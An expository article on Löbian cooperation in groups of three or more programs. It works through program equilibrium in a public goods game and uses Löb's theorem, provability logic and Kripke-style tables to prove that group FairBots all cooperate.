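# Löbian cooperation in groups of three or more programs

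## Programs that read each other's code, and the logic they use

In Löbian cooperation, computer programs can read one another's source code. Each program looks for a mathematical proof that the others will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. The name comes from Löb's theorem, a result in logic that Martin Löb published in 1955. Under suitable conditions, the theorem guarantees that these proofs exist, even though each program's cooperation seems to depend on the others cooperating first.

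Löbian cooperation is a topic in open-source game theory, which studies games between players who can inspect each other's decision procedures. Few real agents have that much access, and *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) treats it as the limiting case of the partial information that agents normally have about one another. Caspar Oesterheld, interviewed by Filan in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), takes it more literally, as a model of what could happen when people delegate decisions to AI systems and publish the code. Most of the known results concern two programs; in a group of three or more, each program needs a proof about all the others.

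### A public goods game for three players

The standard example of failed cooperation is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which two players play once. In Oesterheld's version, each player chooses either to receive one dollar or to have the other player receive three. Whatever the other player does, a player ends up one dollar richer by taking the dollar. Two players who care only about their own money therefore get one dollar each, when they could have had three each.

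A public goods game extends the prisoner's dilemma to a group. Three players each hold 1 unit and choose once, simultaneously, whether to contribute it to a common pool (cooperate) or keep it (defect). An organiser doubles the pool and divides it equally among all three players, whether or not they contributed. If k of the other two players contribute, a player ends up with 2(k + 1)/3 by contributing or 1 + 2k/3 by keeping the unit.

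| How many of the other two contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from keeping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 1 | 4/3 | 5/3 |
| 2 | 2 | 7/3 |

If all three contribute, each ends with 2, and if none does, each ends with 1. When exactly two contribute, they get 4/3 each and the free-rider gets 7/3. A lone contributor gets 2/3 while the other two get 5/3 each.

Keeping pays 1/3 more in every row, because a contributed unit turns into two but only 2/3 of a unit comes back to the player who gave it. In game theory terms, keeping strictly dominates contributing. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing their own choice alone, and the only one here is that all three keep. Yet each contribution raises the group's total wealth by 1 and leaves the contributor 1/3 worse off.

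### Choosing programs instead of actions

Now suppose that each player submits a program instead of choosing directly. Each program receives the source code of the other two and returns either C (contribute) or D (keep), and the organiser pays out as before.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) defined stability for games in which any number of players submit programs that can read each other's code. A list of programs, one for each player, is a program equilibrium if no player could get a higher payoff by replacing only their own program. This is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the moves are programs. The definition needs every program to produce an action. Tennenholtz ensured this by using a programming language without loops. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) also allows a default, such as treating a program that never halts as a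 defector.

A program may ignore its input. CooperateBot always cooperates and DefectBot always defects. Three DefectBots form a program equilibrium of the public goods game, because a player who submits anything else still faces two programs that keep their units. Universal defection therefore remains an equilibrium, although access to source code makes new ones possible. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, prove for two-player games that any equilibrium of the original game in which neither player randomizes remains an equilibrium when programs play the same actions unconditionally.

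The oldest program that does better is a copy-matcher. In the three-player game, it contributes if both other programs match it character for character, and otherwise keeps. Three copies contribute and earn 2 each. If one player submits a different program, the two remaining copies keep, so the deviator gets at most 1. Nobody gains by deviating, so the three copies are a program equilibrium.

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the two-player version of this program to four separate works, by McAfee (1984), Howard (1988), Rubinstein (1998) and Tennenholtz (2004). McAfee used the language of recursion theory, and Howard wrote his version in BASIC. LaVictoire and colleagues named the program CliqueBot. Ken Binmore suggested in 1987 that players might exchange the code numbers of their programs before a game, but he still held that cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma was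 irrational.

Programs that compare texts can stabilise many outcomes besides full cooperation. Tennenholtz proved that the payoffs of program equilibria are exactly those that the game can produce and that give every player at least a certain minimum. This minimum is the lowest payoff to which the other players can hold someone who responds as well as possible. In the public goods game it is 1, since the worst that the other two can do is keep their units. The programs that achieve these payoffs play an agreed combination of actions if all the texts match, and punish the player whose text differs. A program equilibrium can therefore have one permanent free-rider, because the payoffs of 4/3, 4/3 and 7/3 all exceed 1, but it can't leave a lone contributor with 2/3, which is below the minimum.

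This cooperation is fragile because it depends on the programs' texts being equal. Suppose the third player adds a comment to an otherwise identical program. Its instructions are the same as before, but the comparison now fails for all three programs, so they keep their units and each player gets 1 instead of 2. Oesterheld's two other examples are an extra space and a reversed condition, where one player writes "if equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other writes "if different, defect, otherwise cooperate".

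Players who can talk beforehand may be able to agree on one text, as Oesterheld grants. People who write longer programs independently, perhaps years apart, are very unlikely to do so. A program could also carry a list of acceptable partners, but LaVictoire (2013), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, regards this as a partial fix, since the programmer has to name every acceptable program in advance. Players care about how the other programs act, and comparing texts is a poor test of that.

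The most direct way to find out how a program acts is to run it. But if two programs each begin by simulating the other, neither ever finishes. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies programs that avoid this loop by acting without simulating anything in a small fraction ε of cases. With three players, however, a program that simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average, and each of those does the same. If ε is less than one half, the expected number of simulations grows from one level to the next. Proving what a program will do avoids this problem because it doesn't require running the program.

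### Peano Arithmetic and provability

The programs in this literature usually look for their proofs in Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard formal theory of the natural numbers (0, 1, 2, ...). PA has axioms for addition and multiplication, a principle of induction, and fixed rules for deriving new sentences from earlier ones. A proof in PA is a finite string of symbols, and a computer can check whether a string is a valid proof.

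Sentences in PA are about numbers, but a program is a string of symbols, and strings can be encoded as numbers. Under such an encoding, "program 1 returns C when it receives the code of programs 2 and 3" becomes a sentence of arithmetic, which PA may or may not prove. A programmer can use a standard technique called quining to write a program that reproduces its own source code and can therefore search for proofs about how other programs respond to it.

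PA is consistent if it does not prove a contradiction such as 0 = 1, and sound if every sentence it proves is true. Soundness is the stronger property, since a theory can prove falsehoods without contradicting itself. A player who relies on proofs needs PA to be sound, because otherwise PA might prove that another program will cooperate when it will not.

Proofs are also strings, so arithmetic can express facts about them too. For any sentence X, the sentence □X (read "box X") is the arithmetical sentence "there is a proof of X in PA". Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, distinguishes □X, which is a sentence in the language of PA and can occur as a line in PA's own proofs, from "PA proves X", which is a statement a mathematician makes about PA from outside. Two rules connect □X with "PA proves X".

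Necessitation: if PA proves X, then PA proves □X.

Distributivity: PA proves □(X → Y) → (□X → □Y).

Necessitation holds because a proof is finite. If X has a proof in PA, checking that proof is a finite calculation, and PA can prove the result of any such calculation. Distributivity holds because a proof of "if X then Y", followed by a proof of X and the line Y, is a proof of Y. PA can formalize this argument about its own proofs.

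PA proves (X ∧ Y) → X, where ∧ means "and". By necessitation, PA proves □((X ∧ Y) → X), and by distributivity, PA proves □(X ∧ Y) → □X. The same argument works for Y, so PA proves that whenever a joint statement has a proof, each of its parts has one.

Necessitation requires a proof of X, not just its truth, so PA does not in general prove X → □X. The converse, □X → X, says that if PA proves X, then X is true. PA can prove this only for certain sentences, although anyone who believes that PA is sound will accept it for every X.

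### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem identifies those sentences:

If PA proves □X → X, then PA proves X.

In other words, PA can prove that X is true if it is provable in PA (□X → X) only when PA can prove X itself. The proof of the theorem uses a sentence that refers to its own provability. In a more famous special case, X is the contradiction 0 = 1, and □X → X means that PA is consistent. If PA proved this, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1. So PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, which, as Levine notes, is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

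*AI cooperation in practice* (2010), a post by Vladimir Slepnev on the forum LessWrong, includes a puzzle that applies the theorem to a program. The program has access to its own source code and searches for a proof that it returns 1. If it finds a proof, it returns 1, and if the search fails, it returns 0. The puzzle is to work out which number it returns. Several readers answered 0, one of them arguing that the program would first have to determine its own answer, and so on without end.

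The program returns 1. Let X be the sentence "this program returns 1". PA can prove from the program's code that if a proof of X exists, the program will find it and return 1, which is the sentence □X → X. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves X, so there is a proof for the search to find. The argument doesn't require knowing the program's output in advance.

Slepnev set an astronomically large limit on the proofs his program examines. Without a limit, a program looking for a non-existent proof would search forever and never reach the instruction to return 0. LaVictoire and colleagues avoid this problem by letting programs consult an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly reports whether PA proves a given sentence. "The program finds a proof of X" then means the same as "PA proves X". Programs with limited searches need a bounded version of the theorem.

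### FairBot and the result for two players

FairBot is the two-player program that cooperates if and only if it can prove in PA that its opponent cooperates with it. It cooperates with CooperateBot because PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates. It defects against DefectBot because PA proves that DefectBot defects and, being consistent, does not also prove that DefectBot cooperates. FairBot is unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. This is because FairBot cooperates only when PA proves that the opponent cooperates, and PA is sound, so what it proves is true.

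Its behaviour against another FairBot is less obvious, since each will cooperate only on proof that the other does. LaVictoire and colleagues settle the matter with an argument that does not assume the two programs to be copies. Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second", and B the sentence "the second cooperates with the first". From the two source codes PA can prove both

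□B → A and □A → B.

Now take the joint sentence A ∧ B. By the derivation above, PA proves that □(A ∧ B) implies both □A and □B. From □A it obtains B, and from □B it obtains A. Putting these together, PA proves

□(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B),

and this is precisely what Löb's theorem requires. So PA proves A ∧ B. Each FairBot finds a proof of the half that concerns its opponent, and both cooperate.

The argument depends only on what the programs do, so changing a comment or the programming language makes no difference. According to LaVictoire and colleagues, two FairBots will cooperate even if they search for proofs in different formal systems, as long as both systems include a common part in which the argument can be carried out. A pair of FairBots is also a program equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Oesterheld's version, each player receives three dollars. A player who switches to a program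 that defects against FairBot receives only one dollar, because FairBot defects too.

Slepnev's 2010 post contained a second, harder puzzle, about two programs that each search for a proof that both return the same value. He offered a tentative proof that they would cooperate, but warned that he had been studying the logic for four days. His condition is worded differently from FairBot's, but *Is there only one FairBot?* points out that the two are equivalent. In 2012 he posted parts of a draft, *loebian cooperation version 2*, which describes programs that cooperate regardless of "irrelevant details like coding style or comments". LaVictoire and colleagues credit an unpublished draft of his from that year with the first proof that FairBot cooperates with itself, and they reproduce the proof with his permission.

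The wider theory came out of a workshop held in April 2013 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation. Mihaly Barasz, Paul Christiano, Benja Fallenstein, Marcello Herreshoff, Patrick LaVictoire and Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote it up in a paper. LaVictoire announced the paper that June, and later authors cite it as a 2014 work. It placed FairBot in a class of programs that act on provable facts about their opponents, and used modal logic to work out how any two programs in the class behave against each other. Duclaux and colleagues have since used Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, to verify cooperation between programs with limited proof searches.

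Barasz and his co-authors end their paper with a list of open problems, including how games with more than two players differ. They found it easier to imagine two agents with each other's source code agreeing to cooperate than three agents agreeing on how to divide a fixed prize that they lose unless a majority accepts the same split. In his announcement, LaVictoire likewise expected that such games "could be more convoluted still". The rules of the public goods game fix the shares, so the programs have nothing to bargain over. But each program still needs a proof about two others, whose decisions depend on proofs about it and about each other.

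## The group rule and the proof that everyone cooperates

Group FairBot is the version of FairBot for any number of players. It cooperates if and only if it can prove in PA that all the other members of its group cooperate. To write this as a formula, number the members 1 to n and let aᵢ be the sentence "program i returns C when it receives the code of all the other members". The rule is then

aᵢ ↔ □(all aⱼ with j other than i).

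For the three players of the public goods game, this gives

a₁ ↔ □(a₂ ∧ a₃)

a₂ ↔ □(a₁ ∧ a₃)

a₃ ↔ □(a₁ ∧ a₂).

With two members, the rule is the same as FairBot's. In a group of three, it makes no difference whether member 1 searches for one proof of a₂ ∧ a₃ or for separate proofs of a₂ and a₃, since a proof of a₂ followed by a proof of a₃ becomes a proof of a₂ ∧ a₃ with one more line.

Like FairBot, group FairBot is unexploitable as long as PA is sound. In the public goods game, it never contributes while another player keeps.

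It is less obvious that a program following the group rule ever contributes. Levine notes that even two FairBots seem to face an infinite regress. In a group of three the regress branches, because each member needs a proof about two others before it contributes, so the number of chains to follow doubles at every step.

### The proof for three members, and for n

LaVictoire and his co-authors prove their result for two FairBots, and nearly the same argument works for larger groups. Let E be the sentence "everyone in the group cooperates", which for three members is a₁ ∧ a₂ ∧ a₃.

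| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □(a₂ ∧ a₃) → a₁ | Member 1's code |
| 2 | E → (a₂ ∧ a₃) | E contains both parts |
| 3 | □E → □(a₂ ∧ a₃) | Necessitation and distributivity, from line 2 |
| 4 | □E → a₁ | Lines 3 and 1 |
| 5 | □E → a₂ | The same steps with member 2's code |
| 6 | □E → a₃ | The same steps with member 3's code |
| 7 | □E → E | Lines 4, 5 and 6 |
| 8 | E | Löb's theorem, from line 7 |

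Line 7 means that if there were a proof that everyone cooperates, everyone would cooperate. PA can prove this because the members act on the proofs they find. A proof of E would contain what each member is searching for, so it would make E true. Duclaux and colleagues call sentences like E self-fulfilling hypotheses. The truth of such a sentence depends on whether the search for a proof succeeds, so nobody can settle whether it is true before looking for the proof.

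By line 8, E has a proof. Dropping a₁ from its conclusion gives a proof of a₂ ∧ a₃, which is what member 1 is searching for, so member 1 contributes. Members 2 and 3 contribute for the same reason, and each player ends with 2 units. This last step does not rely on PA being sound, because the proof exists, the search finds it, and the code then returns C.

For a group of n members, the table needs one line like line 4 for each member. E implies that all the members other than i cooperate. By necessitation and distributivity, a proof of E therefore yields a proof that they cooperate, and member i's code then gives aᵢ, so □E → aᵢ. Together, the n implications give □E → E, and a single application of Löb's theorem gives E, however large the group is.

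The argument also works when there are more than two actions. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* studies programs that act on provable facts in games with any finite number of players and actions. One of its constructions starts from an equilibrium and a combination of actions that would be better for the players. Each program plays its part in the better combination if there is a proof that all the others play theirs, and otherwise plays the equilibrium. The parts can differ between players and can involve randomizing. The post cites only Löb's theorem to conclude that all the programs play their parts. That is enough because every line of the table still holds when "plays its part" replaces "cooperates".

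Berns's *ModalAgents* (2026) puts the 2014 programs for two players into Lean, with unlimited searches. Duclaux and colleagues cite it as the closest earlier work to their own.

### Which programs can join the group

The table uses only half of each member's rule, the half that leads from a proof to cooperation. Member i's code can therefore be anything at all, provided that PA proves

□(all aⱼ with j other than i) → aᵢ.

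CooperateBot meets this condition, because PA proves that it cooperates whether or not there is a proof about the others. Two group FairBots and a CooperateBot therefore all contribute. A more lenient program contributes if it can prove that at least one of the other two does. It also meets the condition, because a proof that both contribute gives a proof that at least one does.

The condition and the proof concern only a member's behaviour in this group. For example, a program that follows the group rule among three players but always defects in groups of ten can be a member of a group of three.

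The table leaves out the other half of the rule, that a member cooperates *only* if it finds a proof. This half protects the member from being exploited by defectors. The lenient program lacks that protection. In a group with a CooperateBot and a DefectBot, it contributes and gets 4/3, while the DefectBot keeps its unit and gets 7/3. Group FairBot would have kept its unit in that group.

PA has to prove the condition for every member. If it fails for even one, line 7 does not follow, even if that member would in fact cooperate.

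### Where the regress ends

Löb's theorem does all the surprising work in line 8, and the table does not show how. Writing out the proof of the theorem for the sentence E makes the steps visible. It takes one more rule about provability, besides necessitation and distributivity:

Internal necessitation: PA proves □X → □□X.

In words, if X has a proof, then PA proves that it has one. This is necessitation as a theorem of PA, which PA can prove by formalizing the argument for that rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, Löb stated the three rules in the paper that contains his theorem, as a simpler replacement for conditions Hilbert and Bernays published in 1939.

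The proof also needs a sentence that refers to itself. Let S be the sentence "if S is provable, then everyone cooperates". Arithmetic contains such a sentence for much the same reason that a program can contain a description of its own source code. The diagonal lemma guarantees a sentence S for which PA proves S ↔ (□S → E).

| Step | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S ↔ (□S → E) | Construction of S |
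| 2 | □(S → (□S → E)) | Necessitation, from one half of step 1 |
| 3 | □S → □(□S → E) | Distributivity, from step 2 |
| 4 | □S → (□□S → □E) | Distributivity, from step 3 |
| 5 | □S → □□S | Internal necessitation |
| 6 | □S → □E | Steps 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □E → E | The members' codes (line 7 above) |
| 8 | □S → E | Steps 6 and 7 |
| 9 | S | Steps 1 and 8 |
| 10 | □S | Necessitation, from step 9 |
| 11 | E | Steps 8 and 10 |

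In ordinary language, the argument starts by supposing that S has a proof. Then PA proves that if S is provable, everyone cooperates. PA also proves that S is provable, since it can check the supposed proof. So PA proves that everyone cooperates, the members find this proof, and everyone cooperates. This shows that if S is provable, everyone cooperates. But that is S itself, so S has now been proved without the supposition, and everyone cooperates.

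Steps 4 to 6 end the regress of proofs about proofs, so no step needs more than two stacked boxes. Step 5 goes up one level, from □S to □□S, and step 4 uses the two levels together to obtain □E, which is back on the first level. No step follows member 1's reasoning about member 2's reasoning about member 3. The members' codes enter only at step 7, where they lead from □E to E for all the members at once.

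*Open technical problem*, a post that looks for a more intuitive proof of Löb's theorem, describes the theorem as being about self-fulfilling prophecies. If reasoners believe that believing a prophecy would make it come true, they will believe it. The theorem matters to the post because it lets agents in a game reach a conclusion about one another without simulating one another. The group proof also lets them do this. A member's search doesn't even have to involve S, because it will eventually reach any proof that exists and may find a different one first.

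S resembles the sentence in Curry's paradox, "if this sentence is true, then X", from which reasoning that looks valid can derive any X. S has "provable" where Curry's sentence has "true", and this is why the argument cannot prove anything at all. If E is replaced with 0 = 1, steps 1 to 6 remain correct, but step 7 becomes □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. This means that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove, so the derivation stops. For E, step 7 follows from the members' codes, so cooperation depends on what the programs do with proofs and would not result from self-reference alone.

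Löb's theorem answered a question that Leon Henkin posed in 1952: if PA proves that a sentence B is equivalent to its own provability (B ↔ □B), what follows about B? As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the theorem implies that PA must then prove B. In a group of at least two members, all of them group FairBots, E is such a sentence. Line 7 gives □E → E. Conversely, if everyone cooperates, each member has found a proof that all the others cooperate. Every member is covered by someone else's proof, so these proofs together prove E. PA can carry out this reasoning too, so it proves E ↔ □E. E has this property because each program refers to all the others, and no programmer had to write a sentence about its own provability.

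Payor's lemma gives a shorter proof for a slightly different rule and does not need S.

### "All the others" and "everyone, myself included"

Another way to write the group rule is to have each member cooperate if it can prove that everyone cooperates, itself included. The two rules are equivalent, even though this one also requires each program to prove something about its own action. Provability logic gives a compact proof of the equivalence.

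Provability logic, or GL (for Gödel and Löb), is the modal logic that captures what PA can prove about its own provability. It has ordinary propositional logic, necessitation, distributivity and one further axiom:

□(□X → X) → □X.

This axiom is Löb's theorem written as a single formula. If the letters in any theorem of GL are replaced with sentences of arithmetic, PA proves the result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the axiom first appeared in print as a modal principle in 1963, in a paper by Smiley on the logical basis of ethics that did not cover arithmetic.

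Internal necessitation doesn't have to be a separate axiom of GL, because it follows from Löb's axiom. Suppose □X. Then □(X ∧ □X) → (X ∧ □X) is provable, because X is provable by supposition and □(X ∧ □X) implies □X. Löb's axiom, applied to X ∧ □X, then gives □(X ∧ □X), which implies □□X.

For a given member, let a mean "this member cooperates" and o mean "all the others cooperate". The two rules are

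others: a ↔ □o

everyone: a ↔ □(a ∧ o).

A member that follows the "others" rule also satisfies the "everyone" rule. If there is a proof of a ∧ o, there is a proof of o, so the member cooperates. This gives □(a ∧ o) → a. For the other direction, if the member cooperates, then □o holds, and so does □□o by internal necessitation. PA proves □o → a from the code, so by necessitation and distributivity □□o gives □a. Together, □a and □o give □(a ∧ o).

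Now take a member that follows the "everyone" rule. If it cooperates, □(a ∧ o) holds and therefore □o. It remains to show that □o is enough to make it cooperate, and this is where Löb's axiom comes in:

1. (□a ∧ □o) → a, by the rule, because □a and □o together give □(a ∧ o).
2. □o → (□a → a), which rearranges the first formula.
3. □□o → □(□a → a), by necessitation and distributivity.
4. □o → □(□a → a), by internal necessitation.
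5. □o → □a, by Löb's axiom.
6. □o → a, from the second and fifth formulas.

Once there is a proof that the others cooperate, the member needs only a proof that it cooperates too. Such a proof would provably make it cooperate, so by Löb's axiom the proof exists.

The equivalence is an instance of a theorem that Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin proved independently in 1975. If a formula defines a in terms of itself and other sentences, and a occurs in the definition only inside boxes, the theorem gives an equivalent definition in which a does not occur. It also implies that any two solutions of the original definition are equivalent. Here the solution is □o. LaVictoire and his co-authors use the theorem to show that programs gain nothing by searching for proofs about their own actions as well as their opponents'.

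A group can therefore mix members that use either wording. The equivalence also holds for a group of one. Under the "others" rule, a lone member cooperates because there are no other members whose cooperation it must prove. The "everyone" rule becomes a ↔ □a, which is the program in Slepnev's first puzzle and returns 1.

Some changes of wording alter the rule. A commenter on *Is there only one FairBot?* considers a program that cooperates if there is a proof that there is a proof that its opponent cooperates, written a ↔ □□o. This program cooperates with itself and is unexploitable, but □□o is weaker than □o. PA proves □o → □□o, but it does not prove □□o → □o for every o. If PA proved the second implication when o is 0 = 1, then by Löb's theorem it would prove its own inconsistency, which is impossible if PA is sound.

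Other programs can respond to the difference. PrudentBot, from the 2014 paper, cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it and PA+1 proves that its opponent defects against DefectBot. (PA+1 is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent.) PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot but defects against the □□o program, because PA+1 would have to prove its own consistency to show that this program defects against DefectBot. In a group with two group FairBots, however, the □□o program cooperates. PA proves □o → □□o, so the program cooperates if PA proves that the other two do, and this is all the group proof requires of it.

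### Members that use different formal systems

So far every member has searched for proofs in PA, but people who write their programs independently might choose different systems. One member's axioms could be stronger than another's or even contradict them. Two FairBots can still cooperate if their systems share a common core that meets the conditions LaVictoire and his co-authors give in a remark. Löb's theorem must hold for the core, each member's system must prove everything the core proves, and the core must be able to prove that each system does so.

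The remark concerns two programs, but it extends to three. Let PA be the core, and let each member cooperate if and only if its own system proves that the other two cooperate. The following argument can be carried out in PA. Suppose that PA proves E. Member 1's system proves everything that PA proves, so it proves E and hence a₂ ∧ a₃. Member 1 finds this proof and cooperates. The same holds for members 2 and 3. So PA proves □E → E, where □ still means provability in PA, and by Löb's theorem PA proves E. Each member's system contains this proof, so each member finds it and cooperates.

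This argument uses the common core twice. First, to prove □E → E, PA must prove that anything provable in PA is also provable in each of the other systems. If this were true but PA could not prove it, the argument could not apply Löb's theorem. Later, when the members search, their systems only need to contain PA's theorems. Most systems a programmer might choose easily meet the first condition. If a system consists of PA and some extra axioms, PA can prove that every proof in PA is also a proof in the larger system. A member could also use standard set theory, which proves everything about the natural numbers that PA does.

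In the 2014 paper's example, two FairBots search for proofs in systems that contradict each other. One uses PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. The other uses PA plus the axiom that PA is *in*consistent. The second axiom is false, but adding it to PA does not produce a contradiction. If it did, PA could prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. Combining the two systems would produce one that proves everything. Even so, the two FairBots cooperate, because both systems contain PA and the proof of cooperation uses only PA's axioms.

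A program that searches for proofs in PA itself can join these two. If member 1 uses PA, member 2 uses PA with the false axiom, and member 3 uses PA+1, then PA proves that all three systems prove every theorem of PA, so the argument above applies and everyone cooperates. The systems differ on whether PA is consistent, but this does not affect the outcome.

Member 2's extra axiom does make it exploitable, because a group FairBot is unexploitable only if the system in which it searches for proofs is sound. Member 2 could, for example, be in a group with two programs that contribute only if PA proves 0 = 1. PA does not prove this, so both keep their units. But member 2's extra axiom implies that PA does prove 0 = 1, so its system proves that the other two contribute. Member 2 then contributes alone and gets 2/3, while the others get 5/3 each. A common core of axioms is enough for a group to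 cooperate, but each member's safety depends on all the axioms it uses, including those the others do not share.

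## Why the outcome is cooperation and not defection

Three group FairBots all contribute, but it isn't obvious why they don't all keep their units. If all three kept their units, each would be acting fairly, since neither of the others would be contributing. LaVictoire and his co-authors remark that for two FairBots, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem "philosophically consistent". In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) describe asking about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two FairBots with limited proof searches would do. After about five minutes of small-group discussion, about 95% predicted that the searches would fail and the programs would defect.

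### The equations without "provable"

The puzzle is sharpest if the rules leave out proof altogether. Suppose each member cooperates if and only if the other two do:

a₁ ↔ (a₂ ∧ a₃)

a₂ ↔ (a₁ ∧ a₃)

a₃ ↔ (a₁ ∧ a₂).

If any one of the three sentences is true, its equation makes the other two true. So either everyone cooperates or everyone defects, and both assignments satisfy all three equations. Larger groups have the same two solutions.

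Other equations of this kind have no solution. Suppose member 1 cooperates if and only if member 2 does, member 2 cooperates if and only if member 3 does, and member 3 cooperates if and only if member 1 *defects*. Together, these conditions imply that member 1 cooperates if and only if it defects, which is impossible.

In an earlier proposal by van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), each program's action depends on the other programs' outputs, and the outcome is a fixed point, an assignment of actions that satisfies all these dependencies. LaVictoire and his co-authors object that many interesting cases have several fixed points or none, so the proposal does not give an algorithm for finding the outcome.

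### One solution with "provable"

The equations of the group FairBots have a □ in front of every reference to another member:

a₁ ↔ □(a₂ ∧ a₃), and likewise for a₂ and a₃.

These equations come from the members' source code, so they are provable in PA as well as true. A solution must likewise consist of three sentences of arithmetic for which PA *proves* all three equations.

To test "everyone cooperates", put 0 = 0 in place of each aᵢ. The first equation becomes

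0 = 0 ↔ □(0 = 0 ∧ 0 = 0).

PA proves the left side and, by necessitation, the right side as well, so it proves the equation. To test "everyone defects", put 0 = 1 in place of each aᵢ:

0 = 1 ↔ □(0 = 1 ∧ 0 = 1).

This equation is true because PA is consistent and so does not prove 0 = 1. But PA cannot prove the equation, since that would mean proving that 0 = 1 has no proof, and hence that PA is consistent. "Everyone defects" is therefore not a solution.

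In his announcement of the paper, LaVictoire says the asymmetry arises because a proof that one FairBot cooperates leads to a proof that the other cooperates, but a proof that one defects doesn't lead to a proof that the other defects. A FairBot defects only if its search for a proof of the other's cooperation fails. PA can't prove that any unlimited search fails, because it can't prove its own consistency. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, and every search would succeed.

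Testing two candidates does not exclude a third, such as a set of sentences that PA can neither prove nor refute. To exclude a third candidate, LaVictoire and his co-authors use two theorems from Per Lindström's introduction to provability logic. These theorems are a more exact form of the fixed-point result that makes the "others" and "everyone" rules equivalent. Let φ(p, q₁, ..., qₙ) be a formula of provability logic in which the letter p occurs only inside boxes.

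There is a formula ψ(q₁, ..., qₙ), which does not contain p, such that GL proves ψ ↔ φ(ψ, q₁, ..., qₙ). Any letter other than p that occurs only inside boxes in φ also occurs only inside boxes in ψ.

The solution to the equation p ↔ φ(p, q₁, ..., qₙ) is unique in the sense that if PA proves that two sentences each satisfy it, with the same sentences substituted for q₁, ..., qₙ, then PA proves that the two are equivalent.

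Both theorems concern one equation with one unknown. A match between two programs has two unknowns, and the 2014 paper reduces them to one by substituting one program's formula into the other's. Repeating this step works for n programs. Solving the first equation for the first unknown and substituting the solution into the remaining equations eliminates that unknown. The existence theorem guarantees that the remaining unknowns are still inside boxes, so it applies again to the next equation. The last equation has a single unknown, and substituting its solution back gives all the others. Each step has only one solution up to provable equivalence, so the whole system does too.

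For three group FairBots, the calculation is short:

1. The first equation already expresses a₁ in terms of the others. Substituted into the second, it gives a₂ ↔ □(□(a₂ ∧ a₃) ∧ a₃).
2. The solution for a₂ is □a₃. To check this, put □a₃ in place of a₂. The inner box becomes □(□a₃ ∧ a₃), which is equivalent to □a₃, because a proof of a₃ also yields a proof of □a₃. The whole right side then becomes □(□a₃ ∧ a₃) as well, and so it too is equivalent to □a₃.
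3. With these two results, the third equation becomes a₃ ↔ □□a₃.
4. The sentence 0 = 0 satisfies this equation, because PA proves □□(0 = 0). By uniqueness, a₃ is equivalent to 0 = 0, so PA proves a₃. It therefore also proves □a₃, which is a₂, and □(a₂ ∧ a₃), which is a₁.

Uniqueness also explains why differently written programs can cooperate. Programs with equivalent rules produce the same equations, which have only one solution. LaVictoire and his co-authors prove for two players that the programs' actions depend only on their formulas, whatever else their source code contains.

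### Working out the outcome in a table

Elimination becomes laborious when the rules are complicated. A quicker method resembles a truth table, where each row assigns true or false to the letters of a formula. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* interprets this method as one player imagining another's reasoning, and explains that modal logic uses Kripke models in place of the rows. *Kripke model* defines such a model as a set of worlds, a relation that determines which worlds each world "sees", and an assignment of truth values to the letters at each world. The sentence □X is true at a world if X is true at every world it sees.

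For these programs it is enough to consider one sequence of worlds, ranked 0, 1, 2 and so on, in which each world sees all those of lower rank. The rule for boxes is then:

□X is true at rank n if X is true at every rank below n.

There are no ranks below 0, so every sentence of the form □X is true at rank 0, including □(0 = 1). Rank 0 represents the possibility, which PA cannot rule out, that PA is inconsistent and proves everything. At rank 1, PA is consistent but PA+1 is not. At rank 2, PA+1 is consistent but PA+2, which adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, is not. All these systems are in fact consistent, so the actual outcome is the one at high ranks.

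The lower ranks matter because what each system can prove depends on them. PA proves a sentence about the programs' actions if and only if the sentence is true at every rank, and PA+1 proves it if and only if it is true at every rank from 1 up.

FairBot's match against DefectBot is a simple example. FairBot cooperates if □b is true, where b is "DefectBot cooperates". Although b is false at every rank, □b is true at rank 0, so FairBot cooperates there. From rank 1 upwards, □b is false and FairBot defects, so defection is the real outcome. *Modal combat*, an introduction to such matches, gets the same result from the fixed point □(0 = 1), which is false. Because FairBot cooperates at rank 0, PA does not prove that it defects against DefectBot, but PA+1 does. This is why PrudentBot uses PA+1 to check how its opponent treats DefectBot.

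Each program's action in such a table eventually stops changing. If X is false at some rank, □X is false at every higher rank, so a boxed sentence can change only once, from true to false. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* points out that a program's action depends on finitely many boxed sentences, so it can change only finitely many times. The post defines its programs for any number of players. For games with more than two actions, it gives each program one formula per action, and GL must prove that exactly one of them is true.

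The calculation can stop once two successive rows of the table agree on every boxed sentence and every action. □X is true at rank n + 1 if and only if both □X and X are true at rank n, so each row determines the next, and all later rows will be the same.

For three group FairBots, this happens at once:

| Rank | What the members search for | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All provable, since there are no lower ranks | C | C | C |
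| 1 | All provable, since everyone cooperates at rank 0 | C | C | C |
| 2 and above | The same | C | C | C |
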